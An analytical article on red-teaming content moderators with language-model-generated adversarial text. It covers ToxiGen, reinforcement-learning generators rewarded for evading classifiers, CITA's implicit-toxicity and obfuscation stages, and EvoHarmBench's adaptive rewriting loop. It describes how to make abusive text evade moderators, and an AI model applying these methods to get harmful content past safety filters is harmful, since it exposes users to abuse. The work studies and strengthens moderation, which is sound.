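# Red-team testing of content moderation with generated adversarial text, and the limits of such tests

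## How moderation systems are tested with generated text

Content moderation means finding posts, comments and messages that break an online service's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms carry far more text than their staff could read, so software makes many of these decisions, either alone or before a human reviewer. Researchers look for weak points in that software by red teaming, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes as the search for inputs that make a system fail. People used to write these inputs by hand, but language models can now generate thousands of them. Researchers have a model produce harmful text that is hard to detect, then count how much of it the moderation software misses.

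The moderator is the automated system being tested, which labels each text as allowed or not allowed. The generator is the language model that writes or rewrites the test texts. A generated adversarial sample is a text that the generator has written to be harmful but still be labeled as allowed.

### What a moderator does

A moderator needs a policy, a way to compare text with it, and usually a threshold. The policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. They divide a policy into labels that name the forbidden content, principles that justify the rules, and details that specify how to apply them, including exceptions.

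Many moderators are classifiers, models that learn to sort text by training on examples that people have labelled. They learn the policy only through those labels. A newer kind of moderator is a general language model that receives the policy as part of its input. *LPG* (2026) defines the task as taking a text and a numbered list of rules and returning "safe" or "unsafe", along with the numbers of any rules the text breaks. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that accepts a custom policy in free-form prose. With these moderators, the policy is as much a part of the system as the model is. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to bare label definitions, the share of posts that their models flagged roughly halved.

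A classifier normally returns a score for each category of harm, and someone has to set the threshold at which a text is no longer allowed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of five commercial services, explains that customers of such services set this threshold themselves. They also decide whether to delete a text, put it behind an age barrier, add a warning label, or have a person review cases near the threshold.

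A moderator can err by passing harmful text (a false negative, or under-moderation) or by blocking harmless text (a false positive, or over-moderation), and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested all five services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implied hate speech with an equal number of harmless texts. Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Google's own service missed 35.5% and wrongly flagged 39.1%. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.6% and 62.7%, so that measure is of little use to a platform choosing between them.

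Some of Perspective's misses probably come from the threshold rather than the model. Its AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 82.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen hateful text had an 82.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective therefore mostly scored hateful texts above harmless ones, but many hateful texts still fell below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues say, more cautiously, that threshold settings may contribute to the errors.

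Moderation systems also miss much harmful text that nobody has rewritten to deceive them. The direct miss rate is the share of such text that they miss. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, text and images together, and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky's own service, which combines software with human moderators, had flagged no harmless posts in the sample but had caught only 12% of the harmful ones, a direct miss rate of 88%. Google's Gemini 3.5, prompted with the policy, caught 67% of the harmful posts (about 18), but 45% of the posts it flagged (about 15) were harmless. These figures are rough because, with so few harmful posts in the sample, a single one shifts the miss rate by almost four percentage points. Still, they show that testers need to compare a high miss rate on generated text with the direct miss rate before attributing it to the generator.

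### Moderators and chatbots as targets

Much red teaming targets chatbots, and tests of moderation systems take most of their vocabulary from it. This causes confusion because the harm is in a different place. A chatbot tester sends a prompt, which may be polite, and checks whether the reply is harmful. A tester of a moderation system sends text that is itself harmful, which users would read if the system let it through, and checks the label the system gives it.

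The main statistic, the attack success rate, has two meanings. For chatbots, *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of adversarial queries with which the model complies. The paper adds that studies detect compliance in different ways. Some search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, while others ask a language model to judge it. For a moderation system, an attack succeeds when the system labels a harmful text "allowed". A harmless text with the same label does not count as a success, because the label is correct.

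The same software can moderate both social media posts and chatbot conversations. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the five in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, also filters hate speech for ChatGPT. But a safety model's record on chatbot traffic is poor evidence of how well it would moderate a social network. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety model for screening prompts and chatbot replies, on the random Bluesky posts. With Bluesky's policy in its input, it caught half of the harmful posts, and 84% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Llama 4 Scout, the general model that the researchers treat as its base, caught 83% of the harmful posts with the same policy, and 70% of the posts it flagged were harmless.

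### The steps of a test

The common procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers choose seeds. A seed can be a harmful post from an existing dataset, a topic, or a stretch of conversation to which a hostile reply would be natural. This choice largely fixes which harms the test covers.
2. The generator writes a text for each seed, or rewrites the seed itself. In the simplest design all the texts exist before the moderator receives any of them. In an adaptive test the generator revises its texts after the moderator's decisions come back.
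3. A validity check settles which of the texts are harmful enough to count. People can make the check, or an automatic judge, a further model that stands in for them. Either way it has to be independent of the moderator. If the moderator's own label settled what was harmful, every harmful text would by definition be a blocked one, and no test could ever find a miss.
4. The researchers submit the texts to the moderator and record its labels. Often the text goes in alone. In the procedure of Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, for instance, the surrounding discussion helps with writing and validating a text, but the moderator never receives it. A remark whose hostility depends on what came before it is then harder for the moderator than for the judge.
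5. The researchers count the harmful texts that passed.

The validity check is where tests of this kind are most delicate. A generator has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other, since the easiest way to get a text past a moderator is to make it less harmful. Some share of what comes out of step 2 will have escaped detection by ceasing to be worth detecting. (People also disagree about where that line runs, sometimes badly.)

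### Implied harm and disguised wording

Harmful generated texts can be hard to detect for two unrelated reasons. One is implicitness, the degree to which a text implies its harmful meaning instead of stating it. The other is obfuscation, which alters the surface of a text, such as its spelling, while a reader can still work out the meaning.

A mild example from Kang and colleagues, translated from Chinese, shows both implicitness and obfuscation. "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain" is implicit because it contains no insulting words, and the reader has to work out that the writer is calling someone thoughtless. The obfuscated version keeps the sentence but replaces the word for "brain" with a symbol. This changes the characters and leaves the insult as indirect as before.

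Implied and obfuscated texts are worth keeping apart because they point to different faults. A moderator that depends on a list of offensive words will fail on both, but restoring the normal spelling before classification might be enough to fix the failures on obfuscated text. That step would not help with the plain sentence about the keyboard, because its spelling is already normal. Hartmann and colleagues describe implicit hate speech as working through stereotype, sarcasm, irony, humour or metaphor, and all of these depend on what the reader already knows or assumes. A single failure rate over a mixture of implied and obfuscated texts does not show which fault a moderator has.

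### Counting the failures

For a moderator, the attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction:

ASR = harmful texts that the moderator passes ÷ all harmful texts in the test

Kang and colleagues use this form, with an independent judge deciding which texts count in the denominator. Defined this way, the ASR is a false negative rate. It differs from the direct miss rate only in the source of the texts, which a generator wrote to evade the moderator.

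Take an invented test in which a generator writes 1,000 texts. The validity check finds 600 of them harmful and 400 harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 240 | 400 | 640 |
| Blocked | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The ASR is 240 out of 600, or 40%. Suppose now that the researchers skip the validity check and treat everything the generator wrote as harmful. All 640 passed texts then look like successes, and the figure becomes 64%. The extra 24 points come entirely from texts that the moderator labelled correctly. (Dividing the 240 successes by all 1,000 texts gives a third figure, 24%. It describes how productive the generator is, and says little about the moderator on its own.)

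The unchecked figure equals *h* × ASR + (1 − *h*) × *q*, where *h* is the harmful share of the texts and *q* is the share of harmless texts that the moderator passes. Here that is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.64. Even if the moderator blocked every harmful text and passed every harmless one, the unchecked figure for this set would be 40%. The figure also rises as the generator produces fewer harmful texts, which makes a worse generator look more effective. If only 200 of the 1,000 texts were harmful and the true ASR stayed at 40%, the unchecked figure would be 88%.

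Even with a perfect validity check, the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how often a moderator blocks harmless text. A moderator that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. To distinguish a good moderator from a merely strict one, testers also have to run harmless texts through the moderator and report the share it wrongly blocks alongside the ASR.

### Where the method comes from

Hand-built test sets came before generated ones, and the best known of them also checked whether systems wrongly flag harmless text. To build *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 21 people at organisations that work on online hate, read earlier research, and designed 29 tests from what they learned. Eighteen cover different expressions of hate, and the other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble it, such as a post that quotes an abusive remark in order to condemn it. The team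 wrote the cases by hand, many from templates, and had five annotators check each one. They dropped every case with a doubtful label, along with all other cases from the same template, which left 3,728. They also left out humour, because the people they interviewed could not agree on when a joke is hateful. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, but the test set omits some of the texts in which harm is implied. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the design to ten languages.

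The results, from December 2020 and January 2021, are too old to describe any current product, but they show what separate tests can reveal. With a 50% cut-off, Perspective correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, a rival service, correctly labelled 9.0% of the hateful cases and 86.6% of the harmless ones. A test with only hateful texts would have missed Perspective's frequent errors on harmless ones. The individual tests also measured implicit and obfuscated hate separately. Perspective recognised 98.6% of the plainest expressions of hatred, 85.0% of the implied derogation, and 68.2% of the texts that replaced letters with digits. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good score shows the absence of one particular weakness but does not establish a general strength.

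A fixed test set cannot adapt to the mistakes a moderation system still makes. In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had people search for those mistakes. Trained annotators wrote texts to fool a hate-speech classifier, seeing its verdicts for much of the work, and other annotators checked the entries. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the new texts and repeated the process. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts. The share that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last, and from 49.2% to 31.7% for hateful texts alone. Texts that expressed hostility implicitly fooled it 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 18.2% for open threats.

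The annotators got better at fooling the classifier as it improved, so Vidgen and colleagues think the falling error rate may understate the classifier's progress. An error rate of this kind depends on both the moderator and whoever writes the texts, so it doesn't directly measure the ability of either.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human writers of test questions with a language model and used it to test a chatbot. The model wrote half a million opening questions, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers, or 18,444, to be offensive. Only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, so the harm lay in the replies. The team also trained a version of the model to provoke offensive answers, and it succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It kept repeating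 one line of questioning that worked, so the higher rate reflected many instances of much the same failure.

Perez and colleagues used a classifier to detect offensive replies, but they warned that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. A low threshold would catch more offensive replies but raise more false alarms, so they suggested that people or other classifiers confirm what a flawed one finds. When their method is used to test a moderation system, that kind of classifier is itself being tested, so the judgement of what is harmful has to come from somewhere else. If another language model supplies it, the test depends on that model recognising harmful texts that a generator has written to be hard to recognise.

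## The case for generated tests of implied harm

A test can reveal a moderator's faults only on the kinds of text the test includes. Researchers who favour generated tests argue that the usual method, collecting posts from online services and having people label them, produces sets dominated by slurs, swearing and threats. A moderator can do well on such a set and still miss most politely worded abuse.

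### What collected sets leave out

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, checked the abusive posts in eight English datasets against a list of abusive words. They call abuse implicit if it does not depend on such words, as in "You sing like a dying bird". The share of abusive posts that contained a listed word ranged from 32.7% to 76.7%, and was about 76% in the two largest datasets. These figures understate the amount of explicit abuse, because no list is complete. When the team read 500 supposedly implicit posts from each of five datasets, they found that 14.5% on average were explicit, with abusive words that were missing from the list.

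Wiegand and colleagues say that the abuse in large, randomly drawn datasets is usually overwhelmingly explicit, and they do not know why. Perhaps most people who abuse others online do it explicitly, or perhaps annotators notice explicit abuse more readily. If most abuse is explicit, a collected dataset gives a fair picture of what a moderator faces, and a test full of implied abuse exaggerates a minor problem. If annotators overlook implied abuse, collected datasets label it as harmless, and a moderator that lets it through is scored as correct.

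Researchers can find more implied abuse by searching for particular words, topics or forums, but this introduces patterns into the data. Wiegand and colleagues examined Social Bias Frames, a collection of about 45,000 posts, and found that jokes made up 41% of its implied abuse. Most of the jokes from Reddit consist of a question and a short answer. Of the posts that mentioned Jews, 93.8% were abusive. A classifier can therefore score well on this set by recognising a joke's format or the name of a group, rather than what makes a post abusive. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) describes a more general form of this weakness, in which models that rely on prominent words perform poorly on both implied abuse and harmless posts that contain those words.

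Some forms of implied abuse are rare in collected datasets. Sarcasm and insulting comparisons each made up 0.4% of the posts that Wiegand and colleagues read, and euphemism made up 1.8%. Yet comparisons are not an unusual way to insult someone. In a separate dataset of comparisons, collected for another purpose, the team found that two-thirds of the negative ones aimed at a person were abusive, and about three-quarters of those contained no abusive word.

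Generation is supposed to fill this gap. A language model can write sarcasm about any target in any quantity, so researchers do not have to wait for examples to turn up or for annotators to notice them. But Wiegand and colleagues used their evidence to call for smaller datasets, each covering one form of implied abuse and including harmless texts that closely resemble the abusive ones. They warned that more data is not necessarily better. A generated test meets their request only if it includes such harmless texts.

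### Generating statements about groups

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) includes examples of implied harm. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote its 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups. For each group, half the statements were meant to be toxic and half harmless, so a classifier could not succeed by treating the group's name as a sign of hate.

A check against a list of profanities found none in 98.2% of ToxiGen's statements, half of which are harmless. Among the toxic statements alone, the share was between 93.9% and 99.8%, depending on the group. A lack of profanity is weak evidence that a statement is implicit, since a writer can state a hateful belief outright in clean language. Some collected sets had similar shares in the comparison by Hartvigsen and colleagues, with 99.4% for a set of 2,934 Reddit posts and 96.8% for one of 22,584 tweets. By this measure,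 ToxiGen's advantage over the best collected sets lay much more in its size and balance than in the kind of text it contained.

GPT-3 generated most of the statements by continuing a list of examples. For another 14,174, the researchers also used HateBERT, a model trained to detect offensive language, to score each sentence as GPT-3 generated it. The program favoured wordings to which GPT-3 assigned a high probability and which HateBERT misclassified. This produced toxic statements that HateBERT classified as harmless and harmless ones that it classified as toxic.

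People labelled only a small share of the generated statements. Three annotators rated each of 792 statements for harm on a five-point scale. All three agreed on 55% of them, and at least two agreed on 93%. The same pool of annotators then labelled another 8,960. Every other statement takes its label from its prompt, so it counts as toxic if the examples in the prompt were toxic. Among statements intended to be toxic, annotators judged 66.9% of those written with HateBERT in the loop to be toxic, and 57.9% of the rest. A tester who relied on the prompt labels would count many correct decisions as misses.

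Among the statements that people confirmed as toxic, HateBERT missed 59.0% of those written against it and 26.9% of the others. The difference shows that the method worked on its target, but it is little evidence about other classifiers. In a smaller experiment, Hartvigsen and colleagues used the same 62 toxic prompts to generate statements with and without HateBERT in the loop. With HateBERT, 25 of the statements were toxic, compared with 42 without it, and the average harm rating was 2.97 instead of 3.75. The larger sample shows no such drop, but the two methods had different prompts there, so the small experiment is better evidence of how involving the classifier changes a text.

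The team also trained classifiers on ToxiGen and tested them on texts that people had written. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on Social Bias Frames, and from 0.47 to 0.66 on texts that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote to fool a classifier. Training on GPT-3's statements evidently helped HateBERT classify human writing. But the baseline was HateBERT without extra training, so the comparison cannot show that generated texts improve a classifier more than the same number of collected texts would.

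Later testing of commercial services supports the claim that implied hate is harder to detect. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a collection of real comments with mostly explicit hate, and 51.9% of those in ToxiGen. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless texts in each, so it was not more lenient overall on ToxiGen. The Civil Comments texts are longer, averaging 48 words, which may explain part of the gap, since the services seemed to do better on longer texts.

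The audit also covered Social Bias Frames, a dataset whose implied hate was written by people. The five services missed between 22% and 55% of that hate. OpenAI's service missed more of it (53.4%) than of ToxiGen's machine-written hate (33.2%), while Amazon's missed more of ToxiGen's. The services therefore have trouble with implied hate, but these results do not show that machine-written examples are consistently harder to detect.

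ToxiGen is still in use. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) uses it to test a moderation system, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as one reason for its own stress test.

### Training a generator to imply

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) covered a wider range of harm than ToxiGen, which consists of statements about groups. They generated replies in conversation, which could also insult the user, agree with something toxic the user had said, or mislead on a sensitive topic. Their test used 311 remarks that crowdworkers had written to provoke chatbots.

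The researchers used two generators. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, for replies that implied something toxic without saying it. They also trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, each text the model produces is scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce texts like those that scored well.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded replies only when a classifier judged them harmless, 20.9% of the replies were toxic. The share rose to 58.8% when they added a second model to the reward, which they had trained to prefer implied toxicity to both open toxicity and harmless text.

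Three annotators, all students of English, labelled every reply as toxic or not. The miss rates count only the replies labelled toxic, roughly 180 from each generator. The table compares these replies with ToxiGen and with Latent Hatred, a set of implied hate collected from Twitter.

| Share of toxic texts missed | Latent Hatred | ToxiGen | GPT-3.5-turbo | Trained LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
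| Perspective | 72.9% | 72.3% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.6% | 67.9% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 42.1% | 34.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Classifier trained on chatbot dialogues | 16.1% | 20.9% | 64.1% | 90.2% |
| Davinci003, a prompted OpenAI model | 11.4% | 9.2% | 58.5% | 62.9% |

Every classifier missed replies from GPT-3.5-turbo, which had no special training, far more often than it missed examples from the older sets. Reinforcement learning had the largest effect on the classifier whose verdicts were part of the reward, raising its miss rate by 26 points compared with the same LLaMA model before reinforcement learning. Miss rates also rose for the other four classifiers, which played no part in the training, but by only 2.5 to 13.5 points.

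One year after ToxiGen's release, Davinci003 missed only 9% of its examples. Once published, a generated set is as fixed as a collected one, and it can become too easy for later models.

Implicitness may not explain the whole difference between the old sets and the new replies. The replies are conversational, and many are several sentences long and sound reasonable, while Latent Hatred consists of tweets. A classifier trained on short hostile posts could fail on the new replies simply because they differ from its training data.

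Still, the replies contain the forms that Wiegand and colleagues rarely found. Wen and colleagues listed the rhetorical devices in the trained model's toxic replies to a sample of 50 remarks. Sarcasm made up 34.9% of the devices and euphemism 19.0%, compared with 0.4% and 1.8% of the collected posts. The two counts use different categories and units, so little can be concluded beyond the direction of the difference. That direction supports generating tests, since a collected test would include few examples of these forms. It also means that the mix of devices reflects the model and its instructions, so the miss rate is not an estimate of how much implied abuse would be missed on a real platform.

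Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 of the labelled replies together with the older chatbot dialogues. It caught 78.7% of the trained LLaMA's toxic replies, compared with 9.8% for the classifier trained on the dialogues alone, and it did no worse on the dialogues. Advocates of generated tests see this as their practical benefit, because the test exposed a weakness and its output could then help repair it. However, the new classifier was trained on replies from the same two generators that supplied the test, so the improvement may not fully extend to text from other sources.

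### CITA's three stages

In *Harder to Defend*, Kang and colleagues applied the approach to Chinese text and to much newer moderators. Their system, Chinese Implicit Toxicity Attack (CITA), builds its texts in three stages. They measured the miss rate after each stage, which shows how much implied meaning and altered spelling each add to it.

The seeds were toxic posts from five public Chinese datasets. Most came without a surrounding discussion, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a short one to which each post would be a plausible reply. The researchers discarded mismatched pairs. Of the 13,603 that remained, they used 12,242 for training and held back 1,361 for the test.

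The first step, *harmful intent learning*, used the training pairs to teach Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model with eight billion parameters, to answer a discussion with a hostile reply.

*Implicit toxicity enhancement* then used reinforcement learning to make the hostility less direct. The generator wrote several replies to the same discussion, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. As in the work of Wen and colleagues, the reward had two parts:

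- **Evasion.** GPT-4o-mini acted as a stand-in moderator. A reply gained if the model labelled it safe and lost if the model labelled it toxic.
- **Quality.** GPT-4o-mini also graded each reply on whether it kept its harmful intent, expressed that intent indirectly, sounded natural, and avoided obviously toxic wording.

The quality part is meant to keep the generator from evading the stand-in moderator with harmless or meaningless text. When Kang and colleagues removed that part, the generator produced mostly such text.

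The last step, *obfuscation variant rewriting*, changed only the surface of the text. Four small models each produced one kind of variant, by using characters that sound alike, reordering characters, mixing in traditional script, or substituting emoji. Each variant that still counted as toxic became a separate test text.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect of the second stage. It concerns someone who keeps finding fault in a comment section. The reply generated after the first stage dismisses him as "a quarrelsome nitpicker". The reply generated after the second says he is not discussing the issue but "simply showing everyone what ineffective speech looks like". This later reply is just as contemptuous, but no single word in it shows the contempt.

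After each stage, people checked which replies were toxic. From the same 1,361 discussions, the generator produced 725 toxic replies in the first stage and 1,055 in the second. The second-stage replies were also less direct.

The test covered seven moderators: two commercial moderation services, from Tencent and Baidu, and five general language models asked to classify the text (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B). None of the seven contributed to the reward, which guards against the problem seen in HateBERT's results, where a classifier faces texts optimised against its own outputs. The separation is imperfect, because the generator was itself trained from Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4o-mini comes from the same company as GPT-5.4. Neither connection obviously distorted the results, since neither Qwen3-8B nor GPT-5.4 was the moderator most often fooled.

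| Attack success rate | After harmful intent learning | After implicit toxicity enhancement | After obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 84.14% | 90.33% | 91.78% |
| Baidu | 83.72% | 90.05% | 91.16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.90% | 79.15% | 78.65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.86% | 67.49% | 68.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.17% | 64.93% | 67.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.55% | 44.80% | 46.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.21% | 41.80% | 41.61% |
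| Average | 59.51% | 68.36% | 69.48% |

The miss rate depends far more on the moderator than on the stage. On the finished texts, the rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent differ by 50 points, while the two later stages together raised the average by 10. Tencent and Baidu already missed about 84% of the hostile replies before any training for indirectness, so most of their misses have another cause. Unlike ToxiGen, CITA includes no harmless texts, so the table cannot show whether a moderator with a low miss rate is accurate or merely strict.

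### Why implicitness gets most of the credit

Kang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to implicit meaning, mainly because the average rose by 8.85 points when the replies became less direct and by only 1.12 points when their spelling changed. Less direct replies led to a rise for all seven moderators, ranging from 6 points for Tencent to 12 for Qwen3-8B. After the spelling changes, however, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 missed slightly fewer texts than before.

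The four kinds of obfuscation also had different effects, which partly cancel out in the average. One raised Qwen3-8B's miss rate by 8 points over the unaltered replies, and another lowered it by 3. This may be because a changed character can hide a tell-tale word but can also look odd enough to get the reply flagged.

A breakdown by type of seed post supports the same conclusion. The researchers sorted the seed posts by their main harmful intent and calculated separate miss rates for three of the moderators. After the first stage, GPT-5.4 missed 60.5% of the texts that came from sarcastic posts and 44.4% of those that came from direct attacks. After the second stage, it missed 82.7% and 51.5%. Claude and Gemini showed similar gaps. Sarcasm was already harder to detect before the training for indirectness, and that training widened the gap. Texts from stereotyping posts did not fit the pattern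 as well. They were the easiest for GPT-5.4 after the first stage, with a miss rate of 35.9%, which rose to 59.9% after the second. Three annotators also rated the second-stage texts as more implicit than the first-stage ones.

The conclusion is a little uncertain. The second stage rewarded evasion as well as indirectness, so the 8.85-point increase reflects their combined effect. The missing discussions also matter more for indirect replies than for open insults. The set of texts also grew, from 725 to 1,055. But if the original 725 had kept their old miss rate, the 330 extra texts would have needed a miss rate of about 88% to account for the whole increase, so a change in the mix probably explains only part of it.

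The order of the stages matters more. Kang and colleagues altered the spelling of replies that already contained few offensive words, so there was little to disguise. They did not apply the same changes to the blunter replies from the first stage, where obfuscation might have had considerably more effect. The experiment supports the claim that obfuscation adds little to text that is already indirect, but it does not establish that obfuscation is the weaker method in general.

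### Larger models were not steadily better

Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that larger models were not consistently better at detecting implied insults. The 14-billion-parameter model had the highest miss rate on every type of text, including 65.1% on the obfuscated replies. The 32-billion-parameter model missed 51.0% of those replies, compared with 46.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. One might expect larger models to do better if the misses were mainly failures of understanding.

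The researchers conclude that scale alone does not remove the problem, and the figures for this family support that. The larger models may miss more because they are more lenient, rather than because they understand the texts less well. Wen and colleagues had found a clearer effect of size in the models that generate the text. As their LLaMA models grew from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, the classifiers missed a growing share of the models' toxic replies.

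### Training a moderator on the generated texts

Kang and colleagues also used CITA's output for defence. They trained Qwen3-8B to classify text, using CITA's replies as the toxic examples and posts from the public datasets as the harmless ones. For comparison, they trained the same model on each of the five public datasets separately and on a balanced mixture of all five. Every version received the same amount of training. Each also received the same number of examples, which makes this comparison of generated and collected examples fairer than the one for ToxiGen.

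The test sets came from the same five datasets, with 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless texts in each. The model trained on CITA averaged 91.97% accuracy and the one trained on the mixture averaged 90.83%.

| Accuracy on each test set | Mixture of public data | CITA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 90.80% | 88.80% | −2.00 |
| SWSR | 90.60% | 91.33% | +0.73 |
| SCCD | 84.93% | 93.73% | +8.80 |
| CNTP | 98.53% | 94.53% | −4.00 |
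| ToxiCN | 89.27% | 91.47% | +2.20 |
| Average | 90.83% | 91.97% | +1.14 |

The 1.14-point gap amounts to about 86 of the 7,500 test texts, and it depends entirely on SCCD, a collection of cyberbullying. Across the other four datasets, the mixture scores higher, at 92.30% to 91.53%. The paper reports a single result for each model, so readers cannot tell how much the averages would vary between training runs. Because two-thirds of every test set is toxic, a model that labelled everything toxic would score 66.7%.

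The test sets were also not really new to CITA, because its seed posts came from the same five datasets. Kang and colleagues removed direct overlaps with the test texts, but the generator had still learned its topics, targets and phrasing from those sources. An independent collection of Chinese abuse, ideally one rich in implied abuse, would have been a harder test of whether the training carries over to new data.

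The result is fairly good evidence that, with these five sources, generated replies can replace collected toxic posts as training examples without lowering average accuracy. That could be useful where real examples are scarce or distressing to collect. The gain is too small and uneven to show that CITA's texts are better training material than human ones. The result also cannot show that the gain came from implicitness, because the researchers did not report a version trained only on the blunter first-stage replies.

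## The case for tests that adapt to the moderator

CITA's generator learned from a stand-in moderator, but the seven moderators under test each labelled the finished texts only once, and their labels were not used to write new ones. On a real platform, someone whose post is removed can reword it and try again. Researchers who favour adaptive tests argue that moderators are weakest against these later attempts, so any fixed set of texts, collected or generated, will understate that weakness.

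The argument for adaptive tests comes from computer security. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits Carlini and Wagner with showing that many apparent defences fail against adaptive or more thoroughly tuned attacks. A test built from attacks on other systems is weak evidence of how a moderator will perform against an attacker who studies it.

Fixed tests also go stale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which covers ten models that screen text for chatbots, reports a generalization gap of 57.2 percentage points, possibly because a model had overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on their contents. Researchers could replace a stale test with a new fixed one, but they still could not use it to find out what happens when the writer responds to the moderator.

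### Do people revise what a moderator blocks?

The evidence that users revise their text to satisfy a filter is mixed. *Key to Kindness* (2024) describes a phone keyboard that warned people about toxic messages. They were more likely to revise a message when the warning came as they pressed send than while they were typing. In *RECAST* (2021), people edited toxic comments with a tool that showed them a toxicity model's assessment of the text. Human raters did not reliably find the edited comments less toxic, especially when the original was very toxic.

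However, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that users of ChangeMyView, a debating forum, broke the rules less often after moderators removed one of their comments. Many people who have a post removed apparently comply. An adaptive test represents those who persist, such as spammers or sellers of banned goods, but it cannot show how many such people there are.

### The posts in EvoHarmBench

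Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, give the fullest statement of the case. Most of them work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. They started with 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had escaped the platform's moderation until a user reported it, and each showed signs that its writer had disguised the meaning. (Choosing posts that had already escaped affects what the results say about ordinary traffic.)

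The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that draws users to outside contacts, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Only abuse resembles the hostile remarks in ToxiGen or CITA. Five professional moderators annotated the posts. Two independently recorded each post's category, its plain meaning and how the writer had disguised it, and a third checked their work.

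The posts are good evidence that people disguise what they write, but weaker evidence that they revise it, because a single post doesn't show whether its writer tried a blunter version first.

Jian and colleagues then grouped the posts in each category by meaning. This produced 47 broad groups, which they divided into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. The upper limit stops a few very common kinds of post from dominating the results.

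### How the loop works

For each cluster, the test maintains a strategy, a written instruction for rewriting every post in it. One round has four steps:

1. The generator rewrites all the posts in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator labels each rewritten text and gives a short reason. An automatic judge compares the text with the original and rates how much of the harmful meaning survives.
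3. A model reads these results and diagnoses the main failure. Either the moderator still recognises the harm, or the rewriting has destroyed it. The model then proposes a new strategy.
4. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts.

The loop runs for twelve rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp does all the rewriting, judging and diagnosing, so that differences between results come mainly from the moderator. The model also receives the moderator's reasons, which is probably more than most users learn about a blocked post.

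Scoring whole clusters of similar posts reduces the effect of luck. With enough attempts, some wording of a single post will probably get past any moderator, but that is little evidence that the next post would too. A strategy that works on 20 similar posts reveals a weakness that other people could exploit repeatedly. It also gives the moderator's developers a pattern to fix rather than just one more example.

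However, the researchers choose each strategy by its score on a cluster of posts and then report its success on the same cluster. Some of the final success rate may come from fitting a strategy to those particular posts. Tuning strategies on half of each cluster and measuring them on the other half would show how much. Repeated runs on 20 clusters with three small moderators gave very similar averages, with standard deviations below one percentage point, but every run tested strategies on the same posts used to choose them.

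### Why the score multiplies two signals

Like CITA's reward, EvoHarmBench's score has to keep the generator from succeeding with harmless texts. Jian and colleagues give each rewritten text a value *b*, which is 1 if the moderator passes the text and 0 if it blocks it, and a value *c* from 0 to 1, which measures how much of the harmful intent survives. A strategy's score is the average of *b* × *c* over the cluster.

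An invented example shows why they multiply the values. The last column gives the result of averaging them instead.

| Rewritten text | *b* | *c* | *b* × *c* | Average of *b* and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original insult, unchanged and blocked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A harmless remark, passed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| An indirect insult, passed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

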